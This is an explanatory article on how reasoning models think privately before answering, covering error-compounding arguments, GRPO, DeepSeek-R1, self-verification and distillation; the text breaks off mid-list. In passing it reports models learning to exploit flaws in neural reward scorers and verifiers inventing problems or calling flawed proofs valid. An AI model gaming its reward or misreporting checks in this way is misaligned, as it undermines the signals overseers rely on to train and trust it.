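# Teaching language models to reason in private and then choose what to say

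## What does it mean for a language model to think before it speaks?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question by writing a reply one small piece at a time, and early chatbots showed every piece to the user. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the thinking trace, before they write the reply, called the final answer. The user usually sees only the final answer. "Thinking" here means writing the trace, so a model that thinks for longer writes more text before it answers.

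A private draft lets a model try something, find the mistake and try again before the user sees an answer. It also makes a new kind of failure possible. The draft can contain the right result while the final answer is wrong, because the model left the result out, kept reasoning after reaching it, or answered a question it should have declined.

### One token at a time

The small pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole output y of length L, given a prompt x, as a product:

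P(y₁, …, y_L | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

This is called autoregressive generation because each factor depends on the model's own earlier output. The procedure never deletes a token, so every later step takes it as input. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of such models, since an early mistake can spread through everything that follows. The model can still correct itself a sentence later, as a speaker can, but a user who is reading along will already have read the mistake.

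A base model is trained only to predict text. Training adjusts the network over trillions of words of human writing so that it gives each actual next word a higher probability. The blogger nost (2021) pointed out in *larger language models may disappoint you* that this target differs from getting the right answer. The training text comes from thousands of people, many of them ignorant or confused, and a good predictor has to reproduce their mistakes where they would have made them. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the right one.

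Base models also tend to answer too soon. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the essayist Gwern's website, traces the remedy to July 2020. Early users of OpenAI's GPT-3 found that it failed at simple multiplication when asked directly, but could often manage it when they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem in steps. Academic groups later rediscovered the technique and called it "scratchpad" or "chain of thought". The page's tentative explanation is that the network has no working memory except its own output, and people seldom show their working in print, so a model that imitates print tries to answer at once and guesses.

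### The private draft

A reasoning model is a model trained to write a thinking trace before its final answer, typically with a reward that depends on whether the final answer is correct. The model generates the trace token by token, as it does all its text, and a wrong line stays in the input for every line that follows. But a mistake in the trace matters less than one in the final answer, because nobody has received it yet and a later line can correct it.

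In practice, formatting marks where the draft ends and speech begins. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, calls the contents of the trace "reasoning tokens". OpenAI does not show these tokens to developers but charges for them, and they take up room in the context window, the text that a model can take in at one time. In the guide's example of a conversation over several turns, the questions and answers carry over from one turn to the next but the reasoning does not, so the model continues without a record of the reasoning behind its earlier answers.

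OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, put their reasoning in "analysis" messages and their reply in a "final" message. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks developers to keep the analysis messages in the input when the model pauses to call a tool, such as a search engine, until a final message appears.

According to the guide, models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can write visible text before their thinking and between stretches of it, so they may commit to part of a reply before they finish reasoning. Developers can also influence how much a model thinks. For instance, a code example in OpenAI's current documentation sets the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra to "low".

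### The compounding-error argument

If a model cannot take back any token it writes, even a small error rate should ruin long texts. Suppose that each token is wrong with probability e, that errors are independent, and that a single wrong token permanently spoils the answer. The probability that all n tokens are right is then (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 0.1%, this probability is about 37% for 1,000 tokens (0.999^1000) and roughly 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. Halving the error rate only doubles the length that a model can reach at the same reliability.

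The best-known advocate of this argument is Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher at New York University and, when he made it, at Meta. In the slides for his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he defines e as the probability that a token leaves the set of correct answers, gives the formula, and concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He adds that such models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. The redesign he had in mind was a system that uses a model of the world to search for a good sequence of actions before it acts.

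Accounts of the argument's origin differ. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a LinkedIn post by LeCun from May 2023, while Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, cites LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The arithmetic appeared earlier, in 2021, when a reader of nost's post, writing as janus, calculated that a model with a 99% chance of producing an acceptable token at each step would finish a 100-token task 37% of the time, and one with a 99.9% chance would finish about 90% of the time. This led janus to expect sudden jumps in ability as models improved.

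A fuller version of the case is that a model doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a summary of this argument by a commenter called Razied. A model learns from text that humans wrote, but when it generates, part of its input is text it wrote itself. When analysing a chess game, it may write that the queen has been captured when the queen is still on the board. Chess books don't contain that sort of mistake, so the model hasn't learned how to continue from it and goes on as though the statement were true. Razied thought the fix would be a collection, many times larger than the internet, of model errors followed by human corrections, and considered it unlikely ever to exist.

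Gwern replied in the comments on the post that "inner monologue works". A model reasoning in steps can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with a right one. The probability of error then rises and later falls, which couldn't happen if errors were permanent.

Razied granted this and defended a separate claim, that generated text drifts away from human text as it gets longer. Write p for the distribution of human text and q for the model's. A typical text of n tokens from the model is less probable under p than a typical human text by a factor of e^(−nτ), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and τ = D(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p). D measures how far the two distributions differ, and H measures how unpredictable each one is. Razied took τ to be always positive, but it can be negative, because a model that sticks to its most probable tokens has a low H(q) and can write text more predictable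 than human prose. The post's author also answered that text can be improbable as an imitation of the internet and still make sense.

Miranda traces the disagreement to three assumptions: a constant error rate, independent errors, and no recovery. The natural alternative is to let a model that has gone off track have some chance r of getting back at each step. Over a long text, the share of time on track settles at r/(e + r), where e is the chance of going off track at each step. If e is 0.1%, as before, and r is 1%, the model has about a 91% chance of being on track at token 1,000, compared with 37% without recovery. Even if r is no larger than e, the chance is 57%.

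These percentages describe where the text ends up. The chance that no token anywhere was wrong is still 37%. Recovering from errors is more useful in private than in public. When a reader sees every token, the wrong stretches are part of the answer, but in a thinking trace they do no direct harm as long as the model is back on track when it starts writing the final answer.

Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the assumption that every token has the same error rate. In studies they cite, the risk of error is concentrated in only about 5% to 10% of tokens (factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic). The rest are almost determined by the preceding text. With k key tokens among n, the probability of a correct text becomes (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and all others, and e_non is close to zero. If k stops growing once a text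 has settled its main points, reliability stops falling with length. But they propose this as a hypothesis, and the measurement they rely on, a share of about 9%, does not establish it. If 9% of tokens are key tokens at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and the probability of a correct text still falls exponentially, though more slowly.

LeCun's formula therefore poorly describes a model that can correct itself, but the worry behind it, that errors lead to more errors, has better support. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, so that they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own earlier mistakes in the context made further mistakes more likely. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, but thinking before each answer reduced it.

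It is less clear how much a long trace suffers from the same effect. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a failure rate that grows by a factor of (1 + c) at each step, where c is the influence of earlier errors. If c is 0.01, the rate at step 200 is about seven times the initial rate, but the paper presents the formula as an intuition and does not estimate c from data. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that the probability of a correct response falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. This result assumes that the chance of a correct step itself shrinks exponentially, a hypothesis based on measurements of how much information the steps carry.

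Majumdar proves that an oracle, meaning a checker that is never wrong, can keep accumulated error down if it inspects the text from time to time and repairs it. A model that reviews its own draft is a much weaker checker, and whether private reasoning helps depends largely on how much weaker it is.

### The babbler and the critic

The idea that language models could already produce the raw material of thought, and mainly lacked something to judge it, took shape in 2021, before reasoning models, in an exchange between nost and janus under nost's post. janus argued that mistakes were especially damaging to GPT-3 because it couldn't take them back, since sampling turned a guess into an established fact of the text.

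nost answered with a description of his own thinking. It often felt like a game between a "babbler", which produced fluent monologue in his own voice, much as GPT does, and a "critic", which stepped back to ask whether the monologue made sense, whether it proved too much, and whether there were counterexamples. The critic threw out most of what the babbler offered, and the babbler tried again. For this to work, nost thought, the babbler has to run for a while before there is anything to assess, and the critic has to be free to reject the whole run. GPT-3 had no such freedom. By the time a bad argument was far enough along to notice, it was already in the text.

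Both writers thus identified the same gap, but they disagreed about how much reasoning ability the models already had. janus looked at single runs of GPT-3 and saw real but unreliable general reasoning that a larger system could amplify. One of his experiments partly supports this view. GPT-3 sorted a list of five integers correctly 28% of the time from a plain description of the task, 50% of the time after ten worked examples, and 76% of the time when the request looked like Python documentation. The last prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so the model had more ability than the plain request brought out.

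nost suspected that much of this was memory in compressed form. He also doubted that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, would develop a critic of its own, and expected that one would have to come from a larger program built around the model.

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar idea in 2022, though he was more sceptical. Google had just announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and Hanson thought it was impressive but still basically babbled. It had been trained to predict the next small thing in a conversation, whereas people use conversation to think together. He proposed giving such a system the task of "useful inner monologue", in which it would talk to itself indefinitely and learn from its own monologue to get better at other useful tasks. Hanson admitted he did not know how to do this, and said he would take notice when the main improvements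 in such systems came from it.

Steve Newman's *Process vs. Product*, written the year GPT-4 came out, contains the most specific objection to the optimistic view. It argues that language models are trained on finished texts and never on the work that led to them. The training data includes the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Conan Doyle devised the plots, and working code without the debugging. Schools teach children a procedure for long multiplication instead of just showing them answers. Newman reported that GPT-4 got 3,523 × 5,573 wrong in all ten attempts. On this view, the babbler's fluency is misleading because the training text contains very little of what a critic does. Newman also gave a positive example. A Google tool trained on the sequence of programmers' edits, rather than on finished files, wrote programs the way a programmer does, starting with a working skeleton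 and adding functions one by one.

This holds up well as a diagnosis of base models, and it fits Gwern's explanation of why they guess, but it did worse as a forecast. Newman called language models a side track on the way to human-level intelligence, and listed a few developments that would prove him wrong. One was that models might learn to talk themselves through a complex thought process, perhaps with suitable examples added to their training, which is close to what reasoning models do. By 2023, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, training on monologues that models had generated themselves was standard and had brought large gains. It turned out that models could write Razied's supposedly impossible collection of errors and corrections themselves, at least on problems where a program can check the result.

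In a reasoning model, a single network writes an attempted answer, criticisms of it and a final judgement, all in the same stream of text. Whether it evaluates answers as well as it writes them is an empirical question.

### Finding the answer and delivering it

A model that reasons in private must decide when to stop thinking, whether to answer, and which answer to give. It can make any of these decisions badly even when its reasoning is good, so it helps to distinguish failing to find the right answer from failing to give it.

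An error is a search failure if the correct answer never appears in the model's reasoning or attempts, and a choice failure if it does appear there but the model gives a different answer. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems. The correct answer appears in its reasoning for 70 of them, and it gives the correct answer for 60.

| What happened | Problems |
|---|---|
| Correct answer in the reasoning and in the final answer | 60 |
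| Correct answer in the reasoning, wrong final answer (choice failure) | 10 |
| Correct answer nowhere in the reasoning (search failure) | 30 |

An ordinary test gives this model a score of 60% without separating failures to find a correct answer from failures to choose one it has found. These errors need different remedies. A perfect critic would raise the score only to 70%, because it can choose only from the answers the model has found. If the model searched better but still delivered six in seven of the correct answers it found, finding 80 instead of 70 would raise the score only to about 69%.

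An early hint of the gap comes from nost's tests of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on the list of American presidents. The smaller versions often failed to rank the right name first, but it was frequently among their ten most probable guesses. Much depends on what counts as appearing, since ten guesses will often include the right answer by luck, and almost any trace on a yes-or-no question mentions both options. The distinction is clearest when the answer is hard to get right by chance, such as a long number, and the trace derives it.

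A model that stops reasoning too early may never reach the answer, which is a search failure. If it keeps reasoning after it could have answered correctly and ends up with a wrong answer, that is a choice failure called harmful overthinking.

Abstention (declining to answer, saying that one does not know, or asking for missing information) fits the scheme less neatly. A model that has the right answer and declines to give it has failed at choice. But some questions leave out the information needed to settle them, so no search can find the correct answer. Majumdar expresses this limit as I(X;Y)/H(Y), the information that input and output share divided by the total uncertainty of the output. This ratio is the fraction of the uncertainty about the output that the input can resolve. When it is below one, a larger model or a longer trace cannot resolve the rest. More context sometimes can, and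 in those cases it is useful for the model to ask a question.

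## How is a model trained to reason in private before it answers?

Finished texts contain little of the thinking behind them, and paying people to write it down is expensive. Most methods for training a reasoning model therefore let the model write its own reasoning and reinforce whatever leads to a good result. The methods differ in what counts as a good result and in how precisely they assign credit to the words that led to it.

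### Keeping the reasoning that worked

A prompt alone can get a base model to do some reasoning. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 20.9% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when its prompt contained a few example questions with answers. Adding written reasoning to the examples raised the score to 36.6%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the same change raised its score only from 3.0% to 3.1%.

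In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J on its own reasoning that led to correct answers. The model attempts every question in a training set, writing its reasoning before each answer. A program discards the attempts with wrong answers, and the original model is fine-tuned, or trained further, on the rest. The fine-tuned model then attempts all the questions again, and the process repeats until the score stops rising. GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 60.0% after training to answer directly, and nearly matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On GSM8K, it reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct answers.

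In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. This helped on CommonsenseQA but made little difference on GSM8K, where the final training set covered only 28.7% of the available problems.

Filtering by answer also keeps some bad reasoning. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and some of GPT-J's correct answers followed an argument that only restated the question. Sampling more varied attempts produced more correct answers, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning, and models trained on these attempts did worse.

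### Pauses and unspoken thoughts

Written reasoning gives a model more computation before the answer and a record of intermediate results. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested the extra computation alone in *Think before you speak*. They added a meaningless "pause" token to the vocabulary, appended 10 or 50 copies of it to each question, and ignored the model's output until the last copy. This let the model process the question for longer without writing down any intermediate results.

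A model with 1 billion parameters gained 18 percentage points on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, and 8 on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it gained one point, from 7.5% to 8.5%. The gains depended on including pauses in the original training text as well as in fine-tuning. When the researchers added them only in fine-tuning, the results were mixed, and the GSM8K score fell. The small gain on word problems fits the idea that multi-step calculation needs somewhere to store results, though a model this small has little arithmetic ability to improve.

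Quiet-STaR put words back into the pause and did away with the answer key. Its creators, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral 7B, on ordinary web text. After every token, the model writes several short candidate thoughts, hidden from the visible text. It then predicts the next few words of the real document, using a weighted mix of its predictions with and without the thought. A thought earns a reward when it makes those words more predictable than the other thoughts did:

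reward = log p(next words | text so far, this thought) − log p̄(next words | text so far)

Here p̄ is the average over the thoughts sampled at that point. Suppose one thought gives the real continuation a probability of 0.08 and another gives it 0.02. The average is 0.05, so the rewards are log(0.08/0.05) = +0.47 and log(0.02/0.05) = −0.92. Training makes the first thought more likely. The researchers dropped the negative rewards because this made training more stable.

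Without any training on the test tasks, the model improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Longer thoughts produced larger gains. When the model also reasoned aloud and took a majority vote over eight attempts, its score on a sample of 128 GSM8K problems rose from 40.6% to 47.7%.

Thinking hardly improved prediction of the average token. It helped mainly with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. But Quiet-STaR generates a thought after every token because it has no way to select where one would help, which makes it very slow. A successor, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), shortens the thoughts in stages and finally trains the model to predict without them.

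The reward also shares a weakness with base-model training, because a thought gets the same reward whether it anticipates a writer's mistake or a correct step. Today's reasoning models were instead trained with rewards for correct answers.

### Training with an outcome reward

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The most widely described way to train with one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For each question, GRPO goes through four steps:

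1. The current model writes a group of attempts, each with a thinking trace and a final answer.
2. A verifier, often a simple program, compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group.
4. An update to the network raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one.

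The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so there is no net push toward or away from the group as a whole. An older method, PPO, needed a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

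| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A rare success or failure therefore produces a large update to the model.

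The model learns nothing from a group whose attempts are all wrong or all correct, because every reward equals the mean. (The advantage calculation would divide zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) use a small constant to keep the denominator above zero.) The training setup in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore collects attempts with a non-zero advantage and updates the model only when it has enough of them.

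Larger groups help with hard questions. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, all the attempts in a group of 8 fail 66% of the time, compared with 44% for a group of 16 and 4% for a group of 64. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. But no group size helps if the chance of success is effectively zero, which was also a problem for STaR.

Two measures keep the updates from going too far. One limits the gain from changing a token's probability relative to the model that wrote the attempt. With a limit of 20%, for instance, if a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further gain. The other penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy.

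GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a correct trace is 5,000 tokens long, each token gets +1.73, including any in a pointless detour. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, so that a token's advantage depended on the scores of the steps that followed, but this requires another trained model to score the steps.

The original formula divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong attempt of 1,000. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most software libraries now average over all the tokens in the group instead, and describes this as fairer for long traces.

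### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented early large-scale test of this approach was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe applying GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it examples of reasoning. They suspected that human examples would stop the model from finding better methods of its own.

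DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to using this format. A program compared mathematics answers with the known ones and ran code on test cases. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning because, in its experience, models learned to exploit the flaws of such scorers.

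According to the longer technical version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. Some accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the single-attempt figure as 71.0%, which comes from the first version of the paper.

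The traces grew steadily longer during training, although the model was not rewarded for length. The model began to re-examine its steps and try alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some attempts had probably reached the old limit before giving an answer, and such attempts received no reward for accuracy, however good their reasoning was.

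R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, went through a longer process that alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the larger fine-tuning set at about 800,000 samples. Guo and colleagues measured the model after each stage:

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
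|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable traces | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on selected attempts and general text | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

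In the last stage of training, one trained scorer judged helpfulness from the final answer alone, and another judged harmlessness from both the trace and the answer. The finished model was only slightly better than R1-Zero at the mathematics competition but far better at giving people what they asked for.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant method for training reasoning models. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mainly teaches the model when to use those it already has.

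### What the reward reaches

An outcome reward gives a single score for both the search for an answer and the choice of what to say. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the chance of earning it is s × c, where s is the chance that the correct answer appears in the trace and c is the chance that the model then delivers it. A model that finds the answer 90% of the time but delivers it in only half of those cases has an average reward of 0.45, the same as a model that finds the answer half the time and delivers it in 90% of those cases. The average reward therefore doesn't show whether a model needs to improve its search or its choice.

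All failures also get the same score. Suppose one trace derives the correct answer, doubts it and ends with something else, while another never gets close. Both score 0, as does a model that declines to answer. In the group with 2 correct attempts out of 8, every token of both traces gets −0.58, including the correct derivation.

Comparing attempts can partly separate the credit for deriving an answer from the credit for keeping it. Suppose that, in the same group, 4 attempts derive the correct answer, but 2 of them then abandon it. If we add up the advantages and ignore differences in length, deriving the answer gets a net push of 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.31, keeping it gets +3.46, and abandoning it gets −1.15. Training pushes all three in the right direction, though the derivation gets less credit than it would if no attempt had abandoned the answer. If all 8 attempts derive the answer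 and only 2 keep it, the net push on the derivation is zero, and the training signal acts only on the choice to keep or abandon the answer.

No two real traces derive an answer in the same words, and the same doubt can help in one and hurt in another. Training therefore separates useful steps from harmful ones only on average, over very many attempts, and it cannot do so on questions where no attempt earns a reward. A rising score also does not show whether the model has become better at searching for answers or at choosing among them. To find out, someone has to look for the correct answer inside the traces.

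Training rewards good reasoning only indirectly, by rewarding correct answers. A trace that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out earns the full reward, and so does one that checks an easy result ten times. Guo and colleagues report that R1 still produced excessive reasoning on simple questions.

### Checking as a trained skill

R1-Zero seemed to learn to check its work without being taught, but a model that checks its work may still check it badly. DeepSeek later found a serious weakness in mathematical proofs, where there may be no final number to compare with a known answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often declared faulty proofs valid, even when the errors were obvious. A model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier could easily find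 flaws.

Shao and colleagues trained the assessment directly. They collected 17,503 proof problems and had experts grade a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its grade. The verifier could still get the grade right while inventing problems, so the researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real. When they included this second model's feedback in the reward, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed just as accurate.

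They then trained a proof-writing model to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work. The proof counts for 0.76 of the reward and the assessment for 0.24. If the format is right and the analysis itself is sound, the reward is:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof and s′ is the model's own grade for it. A correct proof scores 1 if the model grades it as correct. A fatally flawed proof scores 0.24 if the model identifies the flaws and 0 if it grades the proof as correct. The model therefore scores highest by finding and fixing problems before it finishes.

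This gives the model a separate incentive to judge its own work accurately, which an ordinary outcome reward does not. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded the proofs. To get these results, the system started with 64 proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds. In a single attempt at the hardest problems, the model often recognised that its proof was invalid but had no room left to fix it.

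Learning to check answers may also make a model better at finding them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models only to judge their own solutions. On six mathematics tests, these models solved problems about as well as models trained to produce solutions, and sometimes better, with short reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's next main model, describes training the same network to both produce and judge answers on tasks that a simple program cannot check.

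### Learning from a teacher

A model can also learn to reason from another model through distillation. In the simplest version, a strong teacher writes traces and answers, and a student learns to reproduce them. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* reports that they did better than a small model trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that a weak model rarely solves a hard question, so most of its groups contain nothing to reward.

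Copying has a drawback that Razied described for base models: the student sees only the teacher's text and gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this. The student writes the attempt, and at each token the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training then reduces the difference between the student's distribution p and the teacher's distribution q, summed over the vocabulary:

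D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

Suppose the student has just derived the correct answer. It gives a probability of 0.7 to a word that begins a needless change of mind and 0.3 to a word that begins the conclusion, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The difference between the two distributions is 0.7 × log 7 + 0.3 × log(1/3) ≈ 1.03. If the student moves to 0.2 and 0.8, the difference falls to about 0.04. The correction applies at the word where the student was about to go wrong, whereas an outcome reward would give the whole trace a single number.

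Several model reports from 2026 give on-policy distillation a central role. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained specialists for different fields with fine-tuning and GRPO, then used on-policy distillation to combine them into one model. Distillation entirely replaced the mixed-task reinforcement learning stage used for the model's predecessor. DeepSeek also trained some specialists with different length penalties, so they differ in how long they reason, and the final model offers three levels of effort.

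*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists, including ones for mathematics, code, search, safety and abstention. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using two, one for reasoning and acting with tools and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. In these systems, the teacher can be a version of the same model trained on one kind of task, and need not be a larger model.

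The method works less well when the teacher and student make different predictions. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures the overlap between their most probable next tokens on text the student has written, and finds the teacher's guidance harder to use where the overlap is low. If the specialists share a base model, the extra training may be unnecessary. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead calculates the combined network layer by layer, using a few hundred answers from each specialist. The combined model matched its mathematics specialist only after the researchers removed a few answers that had got stuck in a loop.

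Distillation still relies on the outcome reward, but at an earlier stage, when the specialists that serve as teachers are trained. A teacher that tends to abandon correct answers will give high probability to the words that begin the switch, and the student will learn to do the same.

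## Does the training teach new reasoning, or when to use what the model already has?

A reward can reinforce only what a model already writes at least sometimes. Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning and only makes a model's best attempts more frequent. Others point to problems that a model could not solve in hundreds of attempts before training but could solve afterwards. The answer affects how hard it should be to train a model to choose well what to say. If the base model already has the reasoning, training only has to teach it which line of thought to follow and when, which could be a small part of the skill or most of it.

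### Sharpening

The view that training concentrates a model on its own best responses is called sharpening. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines it formally. A base model assigns each response y to a prompt x a probability p(y | x). It can also give the response a rating r(y | x), for instance by acting as a judge or by using the response's probability. A sharpened model nearly always gives the response with the highest rating.

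To move towards that point by degrees, training can maximise the average rating minus β times the divergence between the new model and the old one. The best solution is a tilted version of the original distribution:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(y | x) / β)

A smaller β shifts more probability toward highly rated responses. If the rating is the logarithm of the response's own probability, the formula raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if a model gives one response a probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each, the first response's probability rises to 0.47 with β = 1 and to 0.92 with β = 0.1.

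Without this training, a user could get a similar effect by sampling fifty responses, rating them all and keeping the best. Sharpening trains the model to write that response straight away. This can save a lot of computation, because rating a given response is easy, while finding the most probable of all possible responses is computationally intractable in the worst case. Once a model gives more than half of its probability to a single response, taking the most probable token at every step will always produce it.

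All this helps only if the model's rating tracks correctness. If the 0.4 response in the example is wrong, the same training makes the model wrong 92% of the time. Huang and colleagues treat the link between rating and quality as an assumption and offer some evidence for it. They sampled 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one, which often beat taking the most probable token at each step. According to Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Karan and Du (2025) matched the results of reinforcement learning without any training, by resampling from a base model with its own probabilities as a guide.

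An outcome reward replaces the model's rating with a verifier's. This shifts the model toward correct responses, but the result still depends on how often the model already produces them. If r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(1/β), or about 148 when β = 0.2. A success rate of 5% on a problem then rises to 89%, and a rate of 0.01% rises to 1.5%, but a rate of zero stays at zero.

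Huang and colleagues prove a related limit for sharpening. The number of samples needed for training grows with the average of 1/p(y* | x), where y* is the highest-rated response. If the base model writes that response once in a thousand attempts, training needs on the order of a thousand attempts to find it, unless the method explores deliberately and the problem has structure to exploit. On this account, learning to choose well takes many more samples where good responses are rare than where they are already fairly common.

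### Steering a base model at the right moments

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models out of base models. They used nine pairs, each consisting of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. Reinforcement learning alone had produced four of the reasoning models, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 another four, and a mixture of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the last, QwQ-32B. The procedure had three steps:

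1. Record the reasoning model's internal activations for each sentence of its traces, and use a small neural network to sort them into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else.
2. For each category, find a vector that makes the base model write that kind of step when added to its activations.
3. Have both models predict each token of a new solution. If they agree, keep the token. If they disagree, use the reasoning model's activations to pick a category, add its vector to the base model, and let the base model write the token.

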